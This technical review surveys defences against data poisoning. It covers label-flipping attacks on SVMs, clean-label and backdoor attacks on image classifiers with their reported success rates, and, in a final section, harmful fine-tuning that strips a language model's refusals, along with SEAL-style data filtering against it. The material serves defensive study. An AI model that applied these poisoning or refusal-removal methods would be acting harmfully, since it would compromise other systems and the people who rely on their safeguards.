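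Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. Under attack A, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. Under attack B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only attack B causes an error. But the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is 2.21 for attack A and 0.71 for attack B, so an attacker who maximises this loss chooses attack A.

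Their attacker instead maximises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The model still minimises an ordinary loss on the attacked inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, this mainly prevented accuracy from declining late in training. Under a standard evasion attack, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network peaked at 46.7% and ended at 39.9%, while that of a network trained with the new attacker peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%.

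The argument does not directly apply to FLORAL's main setting, which has two classes. The hinge and cross-entropy losses then depend only on the gap between the two scores, so maximising the loss on a single input does not weaken the attack. The conflict returns when the attacker must divide a budget among many points, because one very large error can add more to the total loss than several small ones.

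Bal and colleagues also object that a zero-sum attacker would flip the labels of the points farthest from the boundary, since these have the largest hinge loss after a flip. They argue that such flips are easy to spot and would not prepare the model for attacks on the points that define the boundary. Searching for the most damaging set of k flips is also impractical because the number of possible sets is enormous, whereas ranking points by dual variable takes almost no time.

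However, a dual variable measures how much a point supports the boundary with its present label, not how much damage flipping that label would do. In the example, the point at 2 starts with a dual variable of zero, so the attacker ignores it. Flipping it and retraining gives a model that assigns −1 to everything, which is wrong for two of the four points. Flipping the point at 1 only moves the boundary to 1.5, which causes one error. The effect may be weaker with an RBF kernel, which limits the reach of distant points. Even so, the simulated attacker is not the strongest possible, although Bal and colleagues describe their method as a defence against the strongest attacker.

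### Stackelberg prediction games

The idea of training a classifier as the leader against an attacker with separate goals goes back at least to *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). The follower is an email sender who sees the spam filter and rewrites messages to get past it, which is an evasion attack. Brückner and Scheffer objected to zero-sum models because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. Training a filter against the worst case can therefore make it too pessimistic.

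In their model, the sender incurs a penalty that grows with the squared size of the changes. The sender's best reply has the form φ(x) + τw, where φ(x) is the vector of a message's features, w is the filter's weights, and τ is a single number for each message, normally negative. The learner includes the equation for τ in its own problem, so it accounts for how the reply would change with the filter. In the simplest version, τ is the same for every message, and the problem reduces to an SVM that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

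Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and tested them on later mail from four collections. The table counts the comparisons in which their main version did significantly better or worse than another method.

| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg game in which the sender maximises the filter's loss | 48 | 9 |
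| Game in which both sides move at once | 16 | 14 |

Giving the sender separate goals clearly helped, but the order of moves made little difference. On the collection covering the shortest period, most methods performed about equally well, probably because the spam had little time to change. The advantage over ordinary methods also shrank as the training set grew.

### What the gradient ignores

FLORAL is less of a Stackelberg game than the method it derives from. The gradient in step 3 holds the flipped labels fixed, so the algorithm never computes a hypergradient. A hypergradient would be of little use because, as with linear programmes, a small change in α either leaves the choice of flipped labels unchanged or changes it abruptly.

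Under this formulation, a leader that fully anticipated the attacker would also gain by steering it towards labels that are hard to fit, which is not what a defender wants. The minimum of the dual objective is the negative of the SVM's ordinary training loss, so it is lower when the labels are harder to fit. In the four-point example, it is −0.5 with the original labels and −2 after the attacker flips the point at 1. Holding the labels fixed avoids this problem.

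The algorithm therefore searches for a point where the model is the best fit to the flipped labels and the flips are the attacker's best response to the model. Bal and colleagues call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it is closer to a Nash equilibrium because neither side anticipates how the other will respond.

### Convergence near an equilibrium

The FLORAL paper proves local convergence. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the step size is small enough, α stays close to the equilibrium and converges to it. This is because the k highest-ranked points do not change near the equilibrium, so the attacker always flips the same labels and training becomes gradient descent on an ordinary SVM problem.

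The published proof measures distance by the largest error in any single αᵢ and assumes that a small enough step always reduces that error. That assumption can fail when training points are close together, for example with three points whose pairwise kernel values are 0.9. The argument works with Euclidean distance and an RBF kernel, provided no two training points are identical.

Two further assumptions are harder to satisfy. The first is that the last point the attacker flips does not tie with the next in the ranking. But every point inside the margin or on the wrong side has αᵢ = C, so a tie occurs whenever there are more than k such points, which is likely with heavily poisoned data. The second is that the attacker always flips the same labels near the equilibrium, but the actual algorithm chooses k labels at random from the top 2k, so the flipped labels keep changing. On one of the datasets,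 Bal and colleagues also reduced the step size sharply every 100 or 200 rounds, which would make α settle whether or not it had reached an equilibrium.

The paper also gives a condition for convergence from any starting point. It requires the gap in α between the k-th point and the next to be large relative to the number of flips and the model's sensitivity to them. A tie makes this gap zero, so the condition fails in the same cases.

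### Results on the Moon data

The Moon dataset consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 points and tested on correctly labelled points. To poison the data, they fitted a straight boundary to the clean points and flipped the labels of the points farthest from it. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with C = 10 and γ = 1.

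| Labels poisoned | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.966 (K-LID) |
| 5% | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.964 (K-LID) |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.907 (Curie, K-LID) |
| 15% | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.871 (NN-PGD) |
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.853 (NN-PGD) |
| 25% | 0.768 | 0.717 | 0.721 (LS-SVM) |

K-LID gives less weight to points whose neighbourhoods look unusual, Curie uses clustering to find and remove suspicious points, and LS-SVM relabels points whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels. NN-PGD is a neural network trained against evasion attacks.

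FLORAL lost almost nothing on clean data and gained most at 15% and 20% poisoning. But the results depend on the kernel settings. With C = 100 and γ = 10, Curie scored 0.744 at 25% poisoning and FLORAL scored 0.720. Both values of C are fairly large, which lets a single point have a strong influence. An SVM with a smaller C would have been a useful comparison, since Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that stronger regularisation alone can limit the damage from poisoning.

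Bal and colleagues also report that FLORAL flipped 25–35% of poisoned labels back on this dataset. They do not report how many correct labels it flipped, which makes the rate hard to interpret. The largest k they tried was 25% of the training set, and flipping that many labels at random would also reverse a quarter of the poisoned labels in a typical round.

### Results on film reviews

A larger test used IMDB film reviews, which a classifier has to label as positive or negative. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 20,000 reviews. They also used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to turn each review into an embedding of 768 numbers, and trained the SVM-based methods on these embeddings.

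With 40% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL reached an accuracy of 0.864, compared with 0.772 for RoBERTa and 0.858 for a plain SVM on the same embeddings. About 94% of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from replacing RoBERTa's classifier with an SVM, and FLORAL's adversarial training added only 0.6 percentage points. K-LID and Curie both reached 0.859. With 25% poisoning, FLORAL's lead over the plain SVM was 0.1 points.

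Even the gain from the SVM may be partly an artefact of the embeddings. The paper does not make clear whether they came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean or poisoned labels. If the labels were clean, the embeddings would already separate positive from negative reviews, giving the SVMs an advantage over the RoBERTa model trained on poisoned labels.

FLORAL had a clearer advantage on images of the digits 1 and 7. With 25% of the labels poisoned, it finished at 0.830, compared with 0.741 for the plain SVM and 0.822 for Curie. However, this test poisoned the data using FLORAL's own rule for choosing which labels to flip, so the simulated attacker was unusually close to the real one.

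### Other attacks and the lack of a trusted set

Bal and colleagues also tried three label-flipping attacks devised by other researchers. Alfa searches for label flips that create a large gap in loss between a model trained on the poisoned labels and one trained on the originals. Alfa-tilt and LFA have similar aims. The table gives final accuracy on the Moon data with 25% of the labels poisoned.

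| Attack | FLORAL | Plain SVM | LS-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfa | 0.763 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Alfa-tilt | 0.824 | 0.722 | 0.791 |
| LFA | 0.903 | 0.822 | 0.906 |

FLORAL beat the plain SVM against all three attacks, but only narrowly against alfa. LS-SVM did slightly better than FLORAL against LFA, which LS-SVM was designed to resist, and clearly better against alfa at 10% poisoning (0.954 versus 0.902). But on clean data with the usual settings, LS-SVM reached only 0.881.

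Unlike the grid detector and the retuned penalty, FLORAL needs no trusted set. This is an advantage where nobody can check the labels, but it makes k hard to choose. On the Moon data, Bal and colleagues tried several values of k and report the best result at each level of poisoning. A small k worked best on clean data and a larger one on heavily poisoned data. A defender usually doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned and, without a trusted set, has no clean data for tuning k. To be fair to the other methods, Bal and colleagues used the true level of poisoning to set the parameters of LN-SVM (another SVM-based defence), Curie and LS-SVM, so all four methods could do worse in practice.

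None of the attacks was designed to defeat FLORAL. An adaptive attacker could run the algorithm, see which poisoned labels it tends to reverse, and choose others. A group of neighbouring points with the same wrong label would be a natural choice, because the model can fit them together and they may not rank near the top. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may be less effective in other attack scenarios.

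### Exact guarantees against flipped labels

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) group FLORAL with defences that they say often rely on heuristics and have failed against adaptive attacks. The studies they cite for those failures date from 2017 to 2022, before FLORAL, so they are a reason for caution but don't show that anyone has broken it.

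Some researchers prefer certificates, which prove that no allowed set of flips can change a given prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues had already derived an exact certificate for SVMs by putting the attacker in the outer problem and training in the inner one. They replaced the training problem with its optimality conditions and rewrote the result as a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the worst possible flips without approximation. The certificate also covers very wide neural networks, whose training behaves like that of an SVM with a particular kernel. However, it is practical only for a few hundred training points.

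Mohgaonkar and colleagues make the calculation much faster by choosing a very small C. For an SVM without a constant term, they prove that every αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels, if the absolute kernel values between each training point and the whole training set (itself included) sum to at most 1/C. The inner problem then no longer has to be solved. The prediction is the sign of a sum of votes, and the attacker does best by flipping the largest votes for that prediction first. If the votes are 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, the total is 5. The worst single flip lowers it to 1 and a second lowers it to −3, so the prediction is safe against any single flip.

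With such a small C, all the dual variables would be equal, so FLORAL's ranking would be useless. The small C also tends to reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remains competitive. On CIFAR-10, their method could certify some correct predictions with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, compared with 25–40% in FLORAL's hardest tests.

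## Image classifiers trained on poisons made during training

FLORAL's simulated attacker flips labels without changing the inputs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead changes some training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves every label correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Measuring overall accuracy usually doesn't either, because most of these attacks target specific images, such as one photograph of a bird that the attacker wants the classifier to label as a dog.

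Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, defend image classifiers by making new poisons in every training batch and training the network on them. The defence can use any known attack to make the poisons, and two attacks from 2020 matter most for understanding it.

### MetaPoison

Let t be the target image and P the poisoned training images. The attacker's problem is

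minimise L(t, wrong label; ŵ(P)) over all P within the budget,

where ŵ(P) is again the trained network. Unrolling most or all of the training run, as earlier attackers had done with small models, did not work on deep networks. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, unrolled only two steps. They took a partly trained network, trained it for two steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, measured the loss on the target under the wrong label, and differentiated back to the pixels of the poisoned images.

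When poisons were made with a single network, they overfitted to it, steering that network at that stage of training but failing on a new network with different starting weights. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 24 networks, each at a different stage. After every update of the poisons, each network trained normally for one more epoch (a pass through the training data), and any network that reached the last stage started again from new random weights. Short unrolling makes the hypergradient less exact, but Huang and colleagues argue that it helps the poisons work on networks the attacker has never seen.

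The attack was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With 1% of the photographs poisoned, newly trained networks gave the target the attacker's chosen label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. No earlier clean-label attack had succeeded against a deep network trained from scratch. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also worked more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose training procedure is hidden from users. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

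### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed the inner problem altogether. If an attacker could simply add the target to the training data with the wrong label, each training step would move the weights against g, the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled image. The attacker cannot add it, but can alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient p points in the same direction. The attack takes a network already trained on clean data, holds its weights fixed, and minimises

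1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

over small changes to the poisoned images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

A linear classifier shows how a correctly labelled image can do this. It scores an image as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains by least squares. All the clean images lie at (1, 0) with label +1 or at (−1, 0) with label −1, so training brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value, 0. A target at (1, 2) scores 1, which is correct. The attacker moves one image from (−1, 0) to (−1.1, −0.1) and keeps its label of −1. Only w₂ = −1 fits all the training images exactly, and with that weight the target scores −1. At the original weights, g is (2, 4) and p is (0.11, 0.01), so the cosine between them is 0.526.

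The cosine ignores the length of p, which can mislead the attacker. A poison at (−1.001, −0.1) has a slightly better cosine, 0.534, but moves w₂ only to −0.01 and leaves the target's score almost unchanged. Geiping and colleagues found that cosine matching worked very well on ordinary deep networks, but that minimising the squared distance between the gradients, which takes length into account, sometimes worked better on small ones.

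They also prove that the victim's training keeps lowering the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. The attack enforces alignment at only one set of weights, so the proof does not guarantee success. In their measurements, though, the average alignment stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On a stricter benchmark with a pixel limit of 8, it succeeded in 45% of cases on the same network, while four earlier attacks all scored zero. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison, and the attack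 succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered.

These averages hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) measured the success of gradient matching separately for 100 photographs of aeroplanes and found that it varied substantially. Researchers in this area commonly average over 10 or 20 targets, so their results depend a good deal on which targets they draw.

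### Poisoning each training batch

The defender does not know the target, so the 2021 defence draws substitutes from the training data. Geiping and colleagues write its objective as

maximise, over Δ, the average over targets t of
(the smallest L(t, wrong label; ŵ(P + Δ)) that an attacker can reach by choosing P),

where Δ is the defender's own change to the training images. This is the three-level problem of defence again, with Δ as the defender's move. Both sides alter the same images, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that any algorithm for making poisons can also serve the defence.

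The actual routine is much simpler and contains no Δ. For each batch of 128 images, it does the following:

1. Assign each image at random to the poison part, with probability s, or to the target part. With s = 0.75, this gives about 96 poison images and 32 targets.
2. Take the most common label in the poison part as the wrong label for every target. Random wrong labels would produce gradients that largely cancel out.
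3. Run five steps of gradient matching, which alters the poison images so that their gradient lines up with that of the mislabelled targets.
4. Join the two parts, restore the original labels, and take an ordinary training step.

The network thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite images designed to make it fail. In the linear example, the poison worked because the clean data left w₂ undetermined. A single surrogate target at (1, 1), correctly labelled +1, would bring w₂ from −1 to about −0.01, and the real target would score 0.98. This protection depends on the surrogate targets sharing the relevant features with the real one, so a very unusual target may benefit less.

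The routine only approximates a real attack. It takes 5 optimisation steps instead of the original attack's 250, and it uses the network's current weights instead of a fully trained network. Geiping and colleagues point out that using the current weights favours the defender, who can design poisons for the exact network in training, while a real attacker has to design them on a substitute. The poison part also contains all ten classes, and the most common label typically covers only about 14 of the 96 images, whereas a real attacker would take all the poisons from the class of the wrong label.

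As in FLORAL, the training step treats the simulated attack as fixed and computes no hypergradient. The defence needs no trusted set because it treats clean and poisoned images the same way. But it assumes that the labels are correct, and the defender has to choose a limit on the pixel changes.

Plots of the network's internal features suggest why the defence works. In an undefended network, the poisons gather around the target and cause the network to assign it to their class. A defended network instead gives poisons near the target the target's true label, as if they were mislabelled images of that class.

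### Mixup as a special case

Mixup is a common form of data augmentation, the practice of varying training images to help a network generalise. It blends two images, for example 90% of a dog with 10% of a bird. Some attackers make poisons in almost the same way, by laying a faint copy of the target over a training image. If the defence uses this watermarking attack in step 3, it produces the same blended images as mixup, so Geiping and colleagues call mixup a special case of their method.

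Only the images match exactly. Standard mixup also blends the labels, so it would label this image 90% dog and 10% bird, while the defence labels it dog. Mixup also pairs images without regard to which blends would harm the network.

For attacks that paste patches onto images, the corresponding defence is to train with cutout, which covers part of an image with a grey square, or CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another image. Geiping and colleagues tested several versions of the defence against backdoors triggered by a small patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a logo, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

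| Patches used in training | Success, checkerboard | Success, logo | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 17 minutes |
| Random noise | 30% | 66% | 20 minutes |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 63% | 80% | about 6 hours |
| Taken from other images | 26% | 26% | 17 minutes |

The optimised patches follow the two-level formulation most closely, but they did little or nothing. Geiping and colleagues say this is because the worst patch is hard to find. Pasting in pieces of other images worked best, required no optimisation and added no time.

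### Robustness, accuracy and running time

In Geiping and colleagues' own tests with networks trained from scratch, the defence with s = 0.75 reduced gradient matching's success rate from 90% to 0% and MetaPoison's from 69.5% to 10%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3% in the gradient-matching test, and training took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes. Each result comes from at most 20 trials, and zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

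In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) ran a larger comparison, with 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and a pixel limit of 8, to test their own defence, EPIC. EPIC repeatedly removes images whose gradients have become isolated from those of their class. They had found that only about 8% of gradient-matching poisons make the attack succeed, and that these drift away from their class early in training.

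Three of the other defences are filters. Deep k-NN searches for images whose neighbours in the network's features have different labels, and spectral signatures and activation clustering search for unusual patterns in the features. Differentially private training limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them, so that no small group of images has much influence. All the networks trained for 40 epochs.

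| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 0:15 |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2:25 |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 0:40 |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 0:31 |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.3% | 0:16 |
| Poisoned batches, s = 0.25 | 4% | 91.5% | 1:53 |
| Poisoned batches, s = 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 2:02 |
| Poisoned batches, s = 0.75 | 0% | 88.0% | 2:26 |
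| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0:22 |

Differentially private training adds almost no training time but lowers accuracy by 22 points. Training on poisoned batches preserves far more accuracy but takes 7 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. EPIC is almost as robust and accurate as training on poisoned batches and adds only a few minutes, which weakens the case for simulating the attack.

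The milder settings of s did well in the table against a weak attack. With a pixel limit of 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 35% with s = 0.25, 10% with s = 0.5 and never with s = 0.75. Longer training also helps the attacker. With a limit of 8, the undefended success rate rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200. Yang and colleagues did not run the poisoned-batch defence for 200 epochs because it would have taken about 12 hours for each network and 50 days for all 100.

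Geiping and colleagues also compared their defence with ordinary adversarial training, which is designed against evasion. Their table covers a different setting, in which the defender retrains only the last layer of an existing network and the attacker surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 |
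| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 209 |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, pixel limit 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Poisoned batches, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 |

Training on poisoned batches preserved 11 points more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, with similar robustness and training time. But two of the filters beat both methods and hardly slowed training. Geiping and colleagues note that this setting suits filters because so many poisons cluster around one image. They also gave the spectral filter the expected number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. When they trained networks from scratch against gradient matching, their defence protected them much better than the filters did.

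### Attacks that anticipate the defence

Gradient matching depends on a substitute network that resembles the victim's. Almost any change in how the victim trains, such as a different learning rate, makes the substitute a worse match and weakens the attack. A defence can therefore look strong merely because the attacker did not account for it.

To avoid this, Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute model trained with the same defence and settings. This was the strongest adaptation they found, and the 0% result for gradient matching comes from such an attack. They also tried applying the defence's random alterations while the attacker optimised the poisons, but this obscured the gradients and weakened the attack.

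Some of the evidence comes from less strict tests. The MetaPoison test used poisons that the attack's designers had already published, as did Yang and colleagues' comparison on 100 datasets. Those attackers did not know about the defence, so the low success rates in the first defence table provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

A real attacker may also use a different method from the simulated one. Networks trained against gradient matching resisted several other attacks, sometimes better than networks trained against those attacks. For instance, when the attacker placed poisons on top of the target in feature space, the success rate fell to 15% against networks trained on that same attack and to 0% against networks trained on gradient matching. The defence did worst against the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space and still succeeded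 40% of the time, down from 90%.

### Repairing a network that already has a backdoor

A defender who receives a finished network cannot change how it was trained. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, repair such a network with a small trusted set. Their method, I-BAU, solves

minimise over w the largest value, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C,
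of the average of L(x + δ, y; w) over the trusted set.

The inner problem is to find one pattern δ that causes errors when added to every image, as a backdoor trigger does. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the pattern stops working. When both problems use the same loss, the hypergradient's response term, which accounts for how δ changes with the weights, is zero only at an exact inner maximum. Zeng and colleagues keep this term because they stop the inner search early.

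The response term corrects the gradient when the search for δ stops early. For example, if the loss is δw − δ²/2 and w = 1, the loss is highest at δ = 1, and the true gradient with respect to w is also 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.6, the direct gradient is only 0.6. The response term multiplies the response of δ to w, which is 1, by the remaining slope in δ, which is 0.4. Adding this 0.4 restores the correct gradient. With a neural network the correction is only approximate, but it still removes much of the error from an unfinished search.

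With 5,000 trusted images, I-BAU cut the success rate of a simple patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. Repairs took about seven seconds on average. With 100 trusted images, it cut another backdoor's success rate to 4%, but accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points. I-BAU is much faster than training on poisoned batches, but it needs trusted data. It is also designed to counter triggers, so it offers no obvious protection against targeted poisoning, which does not use them.

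### Tests from 2025 and 2026

I-BAU has performed poorly in later tests. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight backdoors in a ResNet-18, with 5% of the clean training data as the trusted set. After the repair, the attacks still succeeded 34% of the time on average. Most of this came from two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus, which succeeded 94% and nearly 100% of the time, while the other six averaged 13%. Clean-label backdoors are difficult to isolate because the network's response to the trigger is entangled with features it needs for normal images.

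The paper's own method, BI-BAU, is also bilevel. Its inner problem is to find changes to an image that activate the backdoor in the original network but leave the image recognisable. The method's two versions reduced average attack success to 4.8% and 1.4%, and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

A repaired network may also still contain a dormant backdoor. Zhu and colleagues took networks that three other methods had repaired and briefly trained them on data with a few poisoned images. Attack success returned to more than 80% in most cases, while networks that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that repair methods, including I-BAU, still depend heavily on adequate trusted data.

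Results on small images often fail to carry over to large ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the simpler MNIST digits, and only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. In their own tests of selected defences, I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet with every network they used. Only Metasift, which works before training starts, combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate there.

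The poisoned-batch defence has had less scrutiny, and Yang and colleagues' 2022 comparison appears to be the latest direct test. In its trial on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the defence stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% and took seven hours instead of one. EPIC also stopped every attack, with 57.5% accuracy and no extra time.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that removing a backdoor can disproportionately reduce accuracy on the class the attacker targeted. Overall accuracy can hide this loss. In a ten-class problem with classes of equal size, a fall of 30 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 3 points.

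## Language models prepared for harmful fine-tuning data

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a crime. Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset. If this dataset contains harmful requests with answers that comply, the model can stop refusing. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a few passes through the data can be enough to cause this, and that even harmless data can weaken refusals.

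The available defences depend on who runs the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect their data and leave out suspicious examples. SEAL, the method of Shen and colleagues, automates this selection. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control, because anyone can download them and train the model on any data. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which is meant to build a defence into the weights by simulating harmful fine-tuning before release.

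### A loss that stands in for safe behaviour

A classifier's errors are easy to count because it chooses from a fixed list of labels, although training has to minimise a smooth substitute for that count. A language model produces open-ended text, so it can refuse a request in thousands of ways, comply only in part, or agree and then give useless advice. No formula separates the safe answers from the rest, so the outer loss has to measure something simpler.

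SEAL's outer loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a reference answer, divided by the answer's length. Suppose the reference answer is a particular refusal. Model A gives this wording a probability of 1%, other refusals 98% and harmful answers 1%. Model B gives the reference wording 60% and harmful answers 40%. Before the division by length, the losses are 4.6 for model A and 0.5 for model B, so model B has a much lower loss although it is forty times as likely to give a harmful answer. A large and varied set of reference answers makes such an extreme case unlikely, but a low loss doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

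Testing has a similar difficulty. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, but their criteria differ, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose the preferred answer from each pair, while others count the answers that a judge rates as fully harmful.

### Learning which examples to keep

SEAL gives each fine-tuning example i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with σᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Write w for the model's weights and ℓ(w, z) for its loss on example z. The two-level problem is then

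minimise the average of ℓ(ŵ(s), z) over the safe examples z, over s,
where ŵ(s) is the w that minimises Σᵢ σᵢ · ℓ(w, zᵢ) over the fine-tuning examples.

The safe examples are a trusted set, as in the grid detector. But the detector's outer problem had two variables, and SEAL's has one for every fine-tuning example, or 112,000 in the main experiments. With billions of weights in the model, second derivatives are also expensive. Shen and colleagues therefore use a penalty method, which needs only first derivatives. It replaces the inner problem with a charge for not solving it:

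minimise (1 − γ) · (average loss on the safe examples)
+ γ · (weighted fine-tuning loss − its lowest possible value), over s and w.

The second bracketed term is zero only when w solves the inner problem. Raising γ during training increases the penalty, so w moves closer to the inner solution.

The full algorithm trains two copies of the model. At each step, it does the following:

1. Update the main copy on one safe example and one fine-tuning example, scaling the latter by its share.
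2. Update the second copy on the fine-tuning example alone.
3. Lower the example's score if the main copy fits it worse than the second copy does, and raise the score if the main copy fits it better.

Suppose the model has a single weight and the loss on the safe data is w²/2. Fine-tuning example A has the same loss, while example B has a loss of (w − 2)²/2. With equal shares, the second copy settles at w = 1. With γ = 0.5, the main copy settles at w = 0.5. Example B's loss is higher in the main copy (1.125) than in the second (0.5), so its score falls. Example A's loss is lower in the main copy (0.125) than in the second (0.5), so its score rises. Once B's share is close to zero, ordinary training on the weighted data gives a w close to zero, where the loss on the safe data is lowest.

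To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped the second copy in their experiments. They assume that a large enough model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is about zero whatever share each example has. The algorithm then lowers the share of any example that the main copy fits badly. This could penalise harmless but difficult examples. An example with a loss of 3 in both copies doesn't conflict with the safe data, but without the second copy it looks worse than example B. Shen and colleagues justify the assumption for training that can change all of a model's weights, but most of their experiments trained only a small set of added weights.

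After scoring the examples, SEAL keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores and fine-tunes the model on those in the ordinary way.

### SEAL compared with fine-tuning on all the data

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Their main fine-tuning dataset combined 90,000 ordinary instructions and answers from a collection called SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. They kept 80% of the fine-tuning data and compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned on all of it. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model in each row, where 50 means no difference.

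| Fine-tuning data | Helpful and harmless dialogues | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| 80% with wording most like the trusted set (DSIR) | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| All data plus a few safety examples (SafeInstr) | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 |
| 80% chosen by SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| 80% chosen by SEAL plus a few safety examples | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 |

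Starting from Merlinite-7B, SEAL scored 76.7 on the dialogues, far ahead of the other methods, but 61.5 on harmful requests, slightly behind SafeInstr's 62.9. The gains on the smaller Pythia-2.8B were less pronounced. These scores are relative and don't measure how often any of the models still complied with a harmful request.

The test was also easier than a real case would be. The trusted set and the harmless part of the fine-tuning data both came from SlimOrca, so SEAL could have learned to recognise SlimOrca's style instead of safety. Shen and colleagues kept 80% of the data, which is almost exactly the harmless share (90,000 out of 112,000), and a real company wouldn't know that share. However, they found that safety stayed close to its original level when they kept anywhere from 20% to 80%.

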